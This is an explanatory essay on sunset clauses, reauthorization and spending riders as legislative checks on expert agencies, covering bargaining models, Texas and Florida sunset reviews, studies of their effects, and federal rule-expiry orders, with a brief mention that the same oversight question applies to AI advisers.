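# Sunset Clauses, Reauthorization and Appropriations Riders as Checks on Expert Agencies and AI Advisers

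## How an expiry date or a spending limit can give a legislature leverage

A sunset clause ends a law, an agency or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses, periodic reauthorization and appropriations riders give elected members some hold over government bodies that know far more about their own work than the members do. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures had a committee to report on the renewal of temporary laws, according to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007). The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Congress has since put end dates on laws about bankruptcy, immigration, farm prices, taxes and surveillance.

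Scholars disagree about whether these devices work. An end date can make an agency justify itself to legislators who can refuse to renew it, but it can also become a formality that they extend every few years without looking closely at what they are renewing. The same question now applies to AI systems, which officials have begun to rely on for analysis and recommendations. As with an expert agency, the people in charge cannot easily check an AI adviser's work.

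### The three devices

Reauthorization means renewing an expiring law, agency or power, with or without changes. Congress made extensive changes when it renewed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites in 1986. Other programs get a clean extension, which changes only the expiry date. If the legislature does not renew a power in time, the power lapses, as some US surveillance powers did in June 2026.

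The consequences of a lapse vary from law to law. The agency may have to close, an older statute may come back into force, or funding may continue at last year's rate. This fallback shapes the bargaining long before the deadline, because everyone compares the current offer with what they would get if nobody acted.

US federal programs depend on two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program and may recommend how much to spend on it. An appropriation, usually annual, lets the agency spend the money, and riders are attached to this kind of law. A program with only an authorization has duties but no money. Congress can also appropriate money for a program whose authorization has run out, so an expired authorization does not always harm the program.

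A limitation rider is a clause in an appropriation that forbids spending money on a named activity. The agency keeps its legal powers but may not spend money using them for that activity. A rider normally expires with the appropriation that carries it, so its supporters have to win it again every year. Gersen treats the annual spending bills, which covered about a third of the federal budget when he wrote, as closely related to temporary law. But supporters can attach a rider to a must-pass bill, one that legislators will not risk defeating.

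### What the agency knows

Legislators hand work to agencies because they lack the time and knowledge to do it themselves. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Who Controls?* that a member might need years to master tax policy or military strategy, if she could master it at all. The people who have the knowledge then draft the proposals and report on the results. The agency knows more about its work than those who oversee it, which is called information asymmetry.

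The gap does no harm if the agency wants what the legislature wants, and it is manageable if members know enough to tell whether a proposal would leave them better or worse off. Lupia and McCubbins show that when neither condition holds, members may approve a policy that is worse for them than the one they already had.

Such a mistake is hard to undo in a permanent law, because repeal needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. When the First Congress debated whether the new import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison had proposed the end date, and his side won.

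### A worked example

To illustrate Gerry's point, suppose an agency's activity is measured from 0 (none) to 100. The legislature wants 40, and the president, who backs the agency, wants 80. The current level is 70. Each side prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal, and the president has enough allies in Congress to sustain a veto.

Under permanent law, the figure stays at 70. The legislature can pass a bill for 40, but the president prefers 70 and will veto any bill for less.

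Now suppose the law has an expiry date, policy falls to 0 if the law isn't renewed, and the legislature writes the renewal. The legislature again passes 40. This time the president signs, because 40 is 40 points from the president's ideal, while the 0 that would follow a veto is 80 points away. The expiry date has moved policy by 30 points, though no one has learned anything new about the program.

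That result depends on the legislature writing the bill. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed what happens when the other side writes it and voters can only accept or refuse. Their main case was a school official or public bureau that puts a budget to local voters. The voters must choose between the proposal and the fallback, even if they would prefer a different sum, so the worse the fallback, the more they will approve. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the department can get past the voters, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition.

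A legislature can end up in the voters' position if the renewal comes out of a committee friendly to the agency, or reaches the floor too late for anyone to rewrite it. With a fallback of 0, a legislature that wants 40 will accept anything up to 80, because 80 and 0 are equally far from 40 and Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as a yes. The agency's side proposes 80 and gets it, so the sunset clause leaves the legislature 10 points worse off than it was under permanent law.

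The legislature has more leverage when a lapse would hurt it less. If a lapse would leave policy at 20, only 20 points from the legislature's preferred 40, the legislature will reject anything above 60.

| Fallback if nobody acts | Result if the legislature writes the renewal | Result if the agency's side writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
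| 70 (the same as permanent law) | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 |

When the agency's side writes the bill, a fallback of 10 leaves the legislature where it was under permanent law, and anything harsher leaves it worse off. The bottom row has a real parallel. According to Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, US farm price supports would revert to levels in a 1938 law, far above the existing ones. With a fallback of 100, even a legislature that writes its own bill has to settle for 60, because the president would prefer 100 to anything below 60.

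The president's own preference limits the damage. Legislators who regard a lapse as a catastrophe, worse than an orderly 0, might vote for 90 or 100 to avoid it, but a president who wants 80 will not ask for more. Romer and Rosenthal make the same adjustment for a proposer who has a preferred budget rather than wanting the largest one possible.

Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model to sunset laws. A 1976 Senate bill would have made Congress reauthorize government programs at least every five years, reviewing each from zero. They warned that such reviews "may tend to increase the monopoly power of the agencies", particularly if overworked committees grew lax about programs that most members would never let die. They recommended a fallback above zero for important areas of spending. They acknowledged that this argument went beyond what they had formally shown, and for years it remained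 a prediction.

A later rule change in Oregon provided something close to a test. Before 1987, when voters rejected a school budget, the district often fell back to a sum at or near zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed it at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the change sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates outside the model. But legislators, unlike voters in a referendum, can usually amend what they are voting on, so the finding applies best to renewals they must accept or reject whole.

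Congress does draft the terms in the annual spending process. An agency's funding technically falls to zero if no bill passes by the start of the fiscal year, but Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that nobody believes this threat, because carrying it out would hurt the people who made it. Congress instead passes a stopgap, called a continuing resolution. For most of the period they studied, this gave agencies either last year's rate or the rate in the pending bill, whichever was lower. In the example, Congress votes for 40 and last year's figure was 70, so the stopgap provides 40, and a president who wants 80 gains nothing by refusing to sign.

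Kiewiet and McCubbins conclude that the veto helps a president who wants to spend less than Congress but not one who wants to spend more. Data on 43 federal programs and agencies after the Second World War strongly supported this asymmetry. Their model concerns how much money is spent, while a rider concerns how the money may be used, but a president who dislikes one clause in a funding bill is in a similar position and must weigh that clause against the whole bill.

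Legislators vote based on what they think will happen if the law lapses. Suppose members want policy at 40, and a lapse would leave it at 20 because an older statute still gives the agency some of its powers. If the agency convinces them that everything would stop, they think they are choosing between 80 and 0, and they accept 80. This leaves them 40 points from what they want, when refusing would have left them 20 points away.

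### Whether a deadline brings better information

Gersen's case for temporary laws rests largely on the chance that people learn something before the deadline. When legislators act under great uncertainty, he reasons, their first decision is likely to contain mistakes, and a second decision some years later can draw on what they have learned since. The delay also gives fear time to subside, which matters for laws that Congress passes just after a disaster. Renewal also brings lobbyists back to Congress, where members can punish those who misled them the first time. Gersen compares the arrangement to venture capital, where investors provide money in stages and can abandon the project at each one.

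He qualifies much of this himself. Legislators may ignore what they learn, as when Congress extended a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring. They may consider a law less carefully because they expect to revisit it. The results of a temporary measure can also mislead. Firms that know a tax break will end may rush to use it, making it look more effective than a permanent version would be.

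Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that temporary laws have no informational advantage, because Congress can amend an ordinary law whenever it learns something. Congress wrote a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV into statute in 1993 and lifted it in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed. If the original decision was right, a sunset clause only makes Congress pass the law again. To use such clauses well, members of Congress would have to know in advance which of their decisions will turn out badly, and she thinks that unlikely.

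She also draws the opposite conclusion about lobbyists. Repeated meetings with them may lead to capture, where a member acts for an interest group whatever the evidence shows, and each deadline gives members another chance to collect campaign contributions and other favours. A fierce debate over a renewal may reflect only heavy lobbying. Kysar wants Congress to adopt a presumption in favour of laws without end dates, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments, where she expects fewer of these problems.

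The HIV ban does not quite answer Gerry's argument. Congress could lift it because both houses and the president were willing. Where the president likes the existing policy, as in the example, members who discover that it was a mistake can do nothing about it until the law expires. Kysar's point about capture seems stronger, at least for the tax breaks that supply much of her evidence, where a few firms gain a lot and the public hardly notices. Her point applies less clearly to an agency whose work has organized opponents as well as supporters.

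Gersen and *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a later book-length study, both rely mostly on cases to judge whether legislators scrutinize renewals. Gersen acknowledged that he had no comprehensive study to draw on, and found renewals ranging from heavy rewriting to a bare change of date. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislators rubber-stamped most of the sunset laws of the late 1970s and early 1980s, but stopped doing so once Congress began to pass temporary tax cuts in the 2000s. The book also contains a model in which a temporary law induces a lobby to reveal information useful at the next extension, which supports Gersen's mechanism in theory.

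There is a more basic reason to doubt that a renewal is a judgment on the program. Oh argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends on whether a few pivotal people would accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired, and not at all on the temporary policy itself. These people include the president, the median member of the House majority, and the sixtieth senator, whose vote decides whether a bill can overcome a filibuster (a minority of senators blocking a vote).

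In the example, if the fallback is 0, the legislature and the president both want something higher, so they will pass some renewal however badly the agency has performed. If the fallback is 50, the legislature, at 40, would refuse anything higher than 50, and the president would veto anything lower. The policy of 70 then expires and 50 replaces it, although nobody has decided that 70 was a failure. Oh calls this "expiration as gridlock". If he is right, renewal is mainly a sign of how much the pivotal people dislike the fallback. New information can still change the terms of a renewal, which Oh treats separately from whether it happens.

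### When legislators can learn from experts

To use new knowledge in a renewal, legislators need someone to supply it, but the agency has reasons to slant what it tells them. Lupia and McCubbins ask when a listener who cannot judge a claim directly may still learn from it. They identify four circumstances that affect the speaker's incentives and help the listener learn.

Members can learn about a proposal partly from the effort an official puts into it. An official who spends $100 worth of effort shows that the change is worth at least that much to him, and members can infer something about how large a change it is. The split between authorization and appropriation provides similar evidence as a side effect. A new program usually needs an authorization before it can compete for money, so members can judge how badly its sponsors want it by the work they do to get both.

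A penalty for lying deters lies that would gain the adviser less than the penalty. Suppose an adviser will gain $19 if members accept plan X, $24 if they accept plan Y, and $11 if they refuse both, and suppose the penalty for a lie is $10. Compared with a refusal, falsely praising X would gain the adviser $8, which is less than the penalty, but falsely praising Y would gain $13. Members who know these figures can tell which false claims the adviser has no reason to make. In practice the penalty is often a lost reputation, as when members stop seeing a lobbyist who has made one false statement.

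It also helps if speaker and listener want the same outcome, since the speaker then has no motive to mislead. The remaining circumstance is verification, the chance that a second informed party will expose a false claim. This works best when the two parties are rivals, so it depends heavily on how a country's government is organized. Lupia and McCubbins rate the US Congress above the Japanese Diet, and the Diet a little above the British Parliament. Two strong chambers, a separately elected president and competing committees give American members several informed sources with reasons to contradict one another. British backbenchers, the members without leading posts, had few such sources and depended on their party for nomination. The comparison dates from 1994 and is based on the design of the institutions, not on measurements of what members learned.

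In the case Lupia and McCubbins describe, both sides know what the existing policy does, and the legislature is ignorant only about the proposal. That simplification is reasonable for permanent law, where members who refuse a proposal keep a policy they have lived with. Under a sunset clause, the program lapses if members refuse to renew it. Few members have seen a lapse, and the agency is usually best placed to describe one, which is how the agency in the example could pass off a fallback of 20 as 0. Members therefore need a second source on what a lapse would do, as well as one on how well the program works.

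### Four questions for every case

The value of an end date or a spending limit to a legislature therefore depends on a few details, which the same four questions identify in any country or policy field.

- What is the fallback? The power may vanish, shrink to what an older law allows, or carry on with last year's money. A harsh fallback strengthens whoever writes the renewal, unless nobody believes that it will happen.
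- Who writes the renewal? In the example, with a fallback of 0, this alone makes the difference between 40 and 80.
- Who informs the legislature besides the agency? An auditor, a court, a rival committee or an organized opponent can contradict the agency about the program and about the consequences of a lapse.
- Does renewal get a vote of its own? Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the year-end spending packages of the 1980s, onto which members loaded crime bills, housing bills and whatever else they had not finished. A member who objects to one item in such a package has to vote against all of it. Alexander Hamilton, whom Gersen quotes, had something else in mind when he defended the two-year limit on army money: he expected members to declare their view of the army "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents".

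## State agencies that must be renewed or close

American state legislatures have set expiry dates for their agencies far more often than Congress has. Agencies come up for renewal every four to twelve years, depending on the state, and auditors or legislative staff review their work before the vote. Many of these agencies are small boards that license one occupation, such as pharmacy or hairdressing, although some states also review large departments.

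### How the laws spread, and why some states dropped them

In 1974 a convention drafting a new Texas constitution proposed that state agencies expire periodically, but the constitution failed. Colorado passed the first sunset statute in 1976, and Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977. Liberals supported the idea as a way to protect consumers, and conservatives as a way to restrain government. Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, wrote a model law, and by 1982, when it published *The Status of Sunset in the States*, 35 states had followed Colorado.

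Earlier research cited in Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994) linked the adoption of sunset laws to a large state bureaucracy and a legislature whose members had little time, pay or staff. Daniels also found that states usually slow to adopt new policies were among the quickest to pass a sunset law. He suggests that legislatures with plenty of staff had less need of sunset laws because they could already supervise their agencies.

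Weak legislatures then struggled to carry out the reviews. By 1990 twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, and all of them except Illinois lacked the capacity for such intensive reviews, according to a survey by Kearney that Daniels summarizes. Some of these states had closed many agencies before doing so, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas.

South Carolina repealed its sunset law in 1998. *Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006) reports that the state's Legislative Audit Council carried out 117 reviews over 20 years and recommended closing 15 programs or agencies. The legislature closed two minor ones, then concluded that the reviews cost far more than they saved. The paper also cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that replied had at some time had a sunset process, and half of those 32 had given it up.

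### One Texas review from start to finish

Case studies in the Alaska Legislature's committee files follow an early Texas review, of the State Board of Pharmacy, through each stage. The board dated from 1907. Six pharmacists appointed by the governor ran it with a staff of 18, and it regulated 11,717 pharmacists and 4,078 pharmacies. Unless the legislature renewed it, the board would close on September 1, 1981, with a year to wind up its affairs.

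The review began with the board's self-evaluation, due by October 30, 1979, in which the board listed the reforms it thought necessary.

The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then did their own study. The commission had four senators and four representatives. From 1981 it also had two members of the public, who could not have ties to an agency under review. Its staff included lawyers, accountants and economists. They surveyed how all fifty states regulated pharmacists, sent questionnaires to pharmacists and pharmacies, and interviewed drug enforcement officials. The average review took about 540 hours of staff time and cost $8,700. The staff's evaluation was due by June 1, 1980.

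At public hearings, pharmacists testified alongside Planned Parenthood, Common Cause and the Gray Panthers, who campaign for older people. The commission had to send the legislature a final report with a draft bill by December 15, 1980. The commission proposed four classes of pharmacy license instead of one, stronger enforcement powers, and at least two seats on the board for people from outside the profession. It also wanted the board's fee income to go into the state treasury, so that the legislature would decide each year how much the board could spend.

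Texas law allowed only one agency in each sunset bill so that legislators could judge each agency by itself, but the House sponsor of the board's bill attached a generic drug bill that had failed for several years. The legislature passed the combined bill on May 20, 1981, with almost all of the commission's recommendations. An aide to one of the commissioners said the generic drug law passed largely because of the sunset process.

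Everyone involved agreed that the old pharmacy law was out of date, and the draft that the board wrote with the pharmacists' association closely resembled the commission's. The deadline seems mainly to have led the legislature to take up changes that the profession already wanted.

Lawyers and realtors resisted change in the 1979 reviews, and the State Bar and the Real Estate Commission escaped serious change. The Texas branch of Common Cause found that legislators had adopted the smallest shares of the sunset commission's recommendations for these two professions, which had given them the most in campaign contributions. This fits Kysar's warning that every deadline gives lawmakers another chance to collect money, although two professions in one session are too few to show that the money decided the votes.

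The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* describes the sequence that Texas reviews still follow: self-evaluation, staff analysis, public hearings, recommendations, and then either a vote or automatic closure. The staff's early work gives the legislature a bill the agency did not write and a source of information other than the agency.

### How many agencies close

Most agencies survive their reviews, often with changes. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) collected results from eleven states that represented the main kinds of review. Of 505 boards or laws, 104 (21 percent) ended.

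| State | Years | Reviews | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Six others | 2007–2014 | 55 | 3 | 5% |

Ohio reviews far more small boards and temporary committees than any other state, and it accounts for three-quarters of the closures. The share closed falls to about 11 percent without Ohio, and to about 7 percent without Ohio and Texas. Four of the eleven states closed none.

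In Texas, the share of sunset reviews that end in closure depends on what counts as closing an agency. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that the state has completed 603 reviews since 1977 and abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, or 7 percent. It abolished another 54 but transferred their work elsewhere or merged it with another agency's. Including these raises the share to 16 percent.

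In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a sunset bill for it, after reviewers found that the commission had often been passive in critical functions. A separate law moved its work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation, so the state still runs a lottery. Maryland made a similar, smaller change after a 2002 review of electrolysis, a method of hair removal. The state had too few practitioners to support a separate board, so it closed the board and put a new committee under the Board of Nursing.

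A legislature can also renew an agency with changes, rather than close it or extend it as it is. The first two rounds of Texas reviews covered 53 agencies, of which the legislature ended 14 and changed the other 39. In a small sample of later reviews from several states, which Baugus and Bose call unscientific, seven renewals came with significant changes and five without. Maryland renewed its office for cemeteries with 19 changes or recommendations, while California renewed its physical therapy board as it was.

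About 80 percent of the Texas commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, and 76 percent did in 2025. The commission calculates these figures itself and counts a minor change in record-keeping the same as a new governing board. Most of its members are legislators, who have some idea of what their colleagues will accept. Even so, the rate is far higher than in South Carolina, where the legislature closed only two of the 15 bodies its auditors wanted to end.

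Most closures came in the early years. By 1982 sunset laws had ended 271 state bodies, according to Common Cause figures that Daniels cites. Kearney's total for January 1989 was 325, only 54 more. The two surveys may not have counted the same way, but the slowdown is large. It suggests that the first reviews cleared out defunct and redundant boards, which left later reviews with less to close. The closures did not always shrink the government, as Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104.

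Closing a board does not necessarily free people to work without a license. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) identifies eight cases in 40 years of state records in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. It links two of them to sunset reviews, both in Colorado: funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers, who inspect eggs against a light, in 1994. Two others followed court rulings, and Virginia stopped licensing naturopaths in 1972, before sunset laws existed. Alabama dropped its barber license in 1983 and brought it back in 2013.

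Thornton and Timmons blame lobbying by licensed professionals and the high cost of the reviews. Sunset committees sometimes recommended that a state stop licensing an occupation, but legislators ignored the recommendations. Practitioners have a strong interest in keeping out competitors, while customers rarely attend hearings because each pays only slightly more for a service such as a haircut.

States later began to drop licenses more often, but mostly by means other than sunset review. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons, 2021) found 35 more cases between 2015 and 2020, generally the result of broad statewide initiatives. One Rhode Island budget bill accounted for 20 of them. In Texas, however, the sunset process removed 68 types of license, registration and permit in the two legislative sessions before 2025, including those for guard dog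 trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 businesses and individuals had held them.

### Florida's trucking law

Florida let its system of trucking regulation lapse on July 1, 1980, against the wishes of the industry's main association. Since 1929 the state had controlled which trucking companies could carry goods within its borders and what they could charge. By the 1970s the rules covered about a fifth of Florida's trucks. A new company had to pay $500 to apply and then prove to the Public Service Commission that its service was needed. Existing companies set their rates jointly and submitted them to the commission for approval.

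The review that ended this system was one of the most intensive that either house had conducted, according to the case study in the Alaska files. Committee staff sent the commission a questionnaire, and a House committee also had Florida State University set out the issues. Committees in both houses used a performance audit of the program that the state's Auditor General had completed in November 1978. Members also held hearings and met experts on trucking regulation in Washington.

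The House committee expected supporters of the rules to prove that the public would suffer without them, and it decided that they had not. It found the application process too burdensome, the limits on where companies could operate bad for competition, and the system expensive. It also thought that joint rate-setting could raise prices.

The outside work was valuable because it covered the consequences of a lapse, which members usually have to learn about from the agency. Legislators also removed the most alarming consequence by moving enforcement of truck safety to the Department of Transportation in separate bills, so they could end control of prices and entry without giving up safety rules.

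The two houses never agreed on a replacement. According to the case study's timetable, the Senate's bill would have loosened regulation, while the House's would have ended all rate control on January 1, 1981. The Senate appointed members to negotiate a compromise, but the House did not, and the law expired. The lapse gave the House what it had voted for, six months early, so it had little reason to bargain. The Florida Trucking Association had lobbied against total deregulation, but stopping it required a new law that both houses would pass.

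Early reports on the results were favourable. The Florida Chamber of Commerce surveyed the trucking industry and local communities about nine months later. Of those who replied, 44 to 52 percent saw a positive effect, 38 to 48 percent saw none, and 10 percent or fewer saw a negative one. Federal regulators who interviewed carriers and shippers in 1981 found new companies entering the business but considered the long-term results uncertain. Neither survey shows that the university study or the audit changed any votes. The House leadership favoured deregulation, and Congress was loosening federal controls on interstate trucking that same summer.

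### Effects on spending and growth

Baugus and Bose quote a simple comparison by the economist Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, though the difference could be due to chance. He also found no significant differences between types of sunset review.

After that comparison, Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, analyzed state spending and employment and concluded that states with sunset programs spent less while providing more services. He attributed this to legislators' closer supervision of officials rather than to the closure of obsolete agencies. The association was strongest in states that review all their agencies, which carry out the most reviews.

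The two results are compatible. If sunset laws appealed most to states with weak legislatures and inefficient agencies, as Daniels's evidence partly suggests, those states might otherwise have spent more than the rest. Equal spending could then hide a saving, an explanation that Baugus and Bose also offer. Waller's later finding is more informative than the simple comparison, but it depends on how well he separated the effect of the laws from other differences between the states.

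The Texas commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. Part of this total is a forecast that its 2025 recommendations will save a net $135 million over five years. Its staff expect over $147 million from one requirement that the prison department place inmates in rehabilitation programs faster. On these figures, the other recommendations would together cost the state money.

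Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt made a more ambitious claim, about the whole economy, in a 2025 study in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones 2026), the public release of their data and code, covers the American states from 1963 to 2021. It distinguishes between laws under which agencies expire, laws under which individual rules expire, and expiry programs led by a governor.

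For their main estimate, they compared the change in output per person in states that adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states without one. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have grown in parallel without the laws, after adjusting for measured differences between them. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt says that output per person rose by about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The abstract published with the data gives a higher figure, 59.8 percent or $14,000.

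The estimate becomes "meaningfully smaller", in Quandt's words, when the analysis excludes states without good matches. He infers that a subset of states produces the largest figures. Some groups of states that adopted at other times show smaller gains or losses. The gains also tend to taper off about five years after adoption. Jones and Quandt attribute this to a one-time clearing out of low-value agencies, which would fit the early concentration of closures.

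An effect of 27 percent is not credible. It would add about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, when output per person in the United States has normally grown by about 2 percent a year. In a state of five million people, $9,000 per person comes to $45 billion a year. Texas has several times as many people, yet its sunset commission claims only $1.1 billion in savings over four decades. A review can help the economy in ways that a state budget does not record, such as by letting more people enter a trade. But Thornton and Timmons linked only two cases of de-licensing to sunset reviews in the period when most of these gains would have occurred.

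Oil is one possible explanation for the result. Most states passed their sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, when oil prices were soaring. Alaska passed its law in 1977, the year its oil pipeline opened, and Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Wyoming also adopted early. Michigan, Ohio and New York, with their older industries, were among the states that had not adopted by 1982. For a few years, a boom in the oil states and a slump in the industrial ones would look like a benefit of sunset laws. If the matching did not fully account for this, the estimate would be too high, and dropping poorly matched states would lower it. Dropping them did lower the estimate.

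Jones and Quandt also used synthetic control, which compares one state with a weighted mixture of others whose output followed a similar path before the law changed. The result was robust only for Tennessee, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person. That gain came after a 1991 law under which individual rules expire, which is separate from the agency reviews that Tennessee adopted in 1977. The amount is more plausible, but anything else that helped Tennessee's economy after 1991 could have contributed to it.

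Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy, and Jones works for Vulcan Technologies. The institute's announcement, *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, called the paper the most rigorous test to date. The institute's interest in the subject does not make the estimate wrong, and others can check it using the released data.

### A check on waste or a hold over governors

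In what Baugus and Bose call the good-government theory, reviews exist to find agencies that have outlived their purpose and to make the others more efficient. The early closures, the Florida trucking review and Waller's finding on spending all support this theory. But if closures and savings were the only purpose, it is hard to see why states kept their sunset laws after the easy closures were over.

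Baugus and Bose expected to find legislators using the reviews to attract donations and favours from boards and professions that feared closure. They looked for signs of this in the committees that handle renewals. Of the 25 states with information available, five had committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole and four involved the legislature's leaders, but only one state met both conditions. These measures are indirect, and the Texas contributions of 1979 show that money could matter, but Baugus and Bose concluded that it did not explain the laws.

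They argue instead that the reviews help legislatures bargain with governors. After a legislature creates an agency, the agency tends to drift toward the preferences of the governor, who runs the executive branch around it. Legislators can threaten its budget, but a small board often sits inside a large department, and few people believe that legislators will cut off the whole department to discipline one board. A sunset clause gives them a believable threat against that board alone. To keep the board, the governor must then accept some of what they want.

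The argument also depends on time, because most state legislators work part-time while the governor works all year. In *Balancing Power*, Baugus and Bose (2025) count 46 of the 50 state legislatures as part-time and conclude that sunset laws are mainly about power, not efficiency. Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021) tested the same idea statistically and found that one kind of part-time legislature, which they call hybrid, was more likely to use sunset laws. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes, but with sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact."

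An occasional closure keeps the threat believable. Texas let its dental board expire when it failed to reach the compromise legislators wanted with another board. The pharmacy review also fits the theory, because moving the board's fees into the state treasury let the legislature decide on its money every year. The commission made this transfer one of eleven standard recommendations for licensing agencies.

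The other standard recommendations are harder to explain as part of a contest with the governor. They included public members on boards, conflict-of-interest rules, and an end to restrictions on truthful advertising and competitive bidding. These changes targeted the professions, whose members ran the boards that regulated them. The governor had appointed the pharmacy board, but all six of its members were pharmacists. Legislators who renewed such a board were bargaining with an organized occupation at least as much as with a governor, and in 1979 the lawyers and realtors were strong enough to win.

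The bargaining theory better explains the common pattern of few agencies closing and many changing. It is less well tested than its supporters suggest, because a legislature could demand the same changes just to make an agency work better. The two theories differ most clearly in states where different parties control the legislature and the governorship. If reviews are mainly a way to bargain, they should change agencies more in those states than in states where one party controls both.

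The bargaining also depends on staff research. Texas had nineteen full-time staff working on its reviews in September 1981, a large number compared with other states. Gonzalo Barrientos, a Texas senator who defended the process when it was closing few agencies, said that one or two members would find it very difficult to do such detailed work without staff.

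## Agency rules that expire unless renewed

A legislature can credibly threaten to close a small licensing board, but can hardly do the same to its transport department. Nolan (2024) argues in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*, a paper for the Cicero Institute, that state reviews of such large bodies usually produce only small procedural recommendations. He proposes instead to put expiry dates on regulations, the binding rules that agencies write to fill in the details of a law. The agency stays open, but each of its rules ends on a set date unless renewed. The legislature decides on renewals in Tennessee, Utah and Idaho, while in the federal versions since 2021, the agency that wrote the rule decides.

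### Renewal in bulk

In Tennessee, a rule that an agency files in one calendar year expires on June 30 of the next unless the state legislature continues it. Legislative committees question agencies about their new rules, and the legislature then passes a single bill that continues all of that year's rules except any it lists. A rule that survives stays in force until someone repeals or replaces it, so legislators review each rule only once, when it has had little time to show effects. This gives them an early veto but little of the learning that Gersen hoped a second decision would bring.

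In Utah, too, rules expire after a year and a single bill renews them. According to Nolan, the legislature has to name only the rules it wants to drop, and must justify dropping them. The burden of making a case therefore falls on those who object to a rule, though an expiry date is supposed to put it on the agency. Nolan concludes that the process keeps outdated rules in force.

Bulk renewal still gives legislators some power. If they leave one rule out of the bill, the governor cannot save it with a veto, because a veto would let all the other rules expire too. Bulk renewal is therefore useful against a rule that somebody already dislikes, but weak for finding bad rules that nobody has noticed. Quandt says that rule expiry brings benefits only with genuine legislative oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the results for Tennessee, where he and Jones found their most robust gain.

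### Idaho, 2019

Idaho's rules also expired every year, and one bill at the end of the legislative session normally extended them all. In 2019 the two houses disagreed over how much say each should have in approving rules. They adjourned without passing the bill, so the state's entire administrative code was due to expire that summer.

Governor Brad Little then had agencies reissue the rules they wanted to keep as temporary rules, which needed his approval but not the legislature's. They let the rest expire. The federal Department of Energy, in *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), cites Idaho as a precedent for its own expiry dates and says that the state rescinded more than 19,000 regulatory restrictions. Such counts usually tally words like "shall" and "must", so they are a poor measure of how much the deleted text mattered. The department calls the episode a "sunset review process" and does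 not mention the deadlock that started it.

Idaho's legislature lost control of the content of the rules even though the fallback was the loss of every rule. In the earlier example, a fallback of 0 helped a legislature that wrote the renewal, because the president could not restore the program alone. Idaho's governor could restore the rules alone and choose which ones to restore. An expiry date gives a legislature leverage over rules only if the executive cannot reissue them without the legislature's approval.

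### The health department's rule of 2021

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that put expiry dates on most of its regulations. A regulation would expire if the department failed to review it in time, and Congress had no part in the renewals.

The economist James Broughel, whose research informed the department's economic analysis, defended the approach to a Kansas Senate committee. In *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, he argues that governments often require agencies to review old rules, but agencies don't take the reviews seriously because nothing happens if they skip them. With automatic expiry, an agency that skips a review loses the rule. He also told the committee that such reviews tend to run smoothly and create no significant uncertainty, and that some classes of rules should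 be exempt, as the department had done for some rules it already reviewed every year.

The Biden administration withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect, so it doesn't show whether the department could have done the reviews. Because the expiry dates were set by regulation, a new administration could withdraw them without asking Congress. Removing a sunset clause in a statute would have required a new statute.

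### Executive Order 14270

Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with Executive Order 14270. The order, which the White House published as *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, covers ten agencies and parts of agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and the federal wildlife service. It works as follows:

- By September 30, 2025, each agency had to issue a "sunset rule" giving its existing regulations under listed statutes an expiry date one year after the sunset rule took effect.
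- Before a regulation expires, the agency must let the public comment on its costs and benefits. The agency may then extend the date if it finds an extension warranted.
- It may extend as often as it likes, but never to a date more than five years ahead. Amending a regulation does not reset its date.
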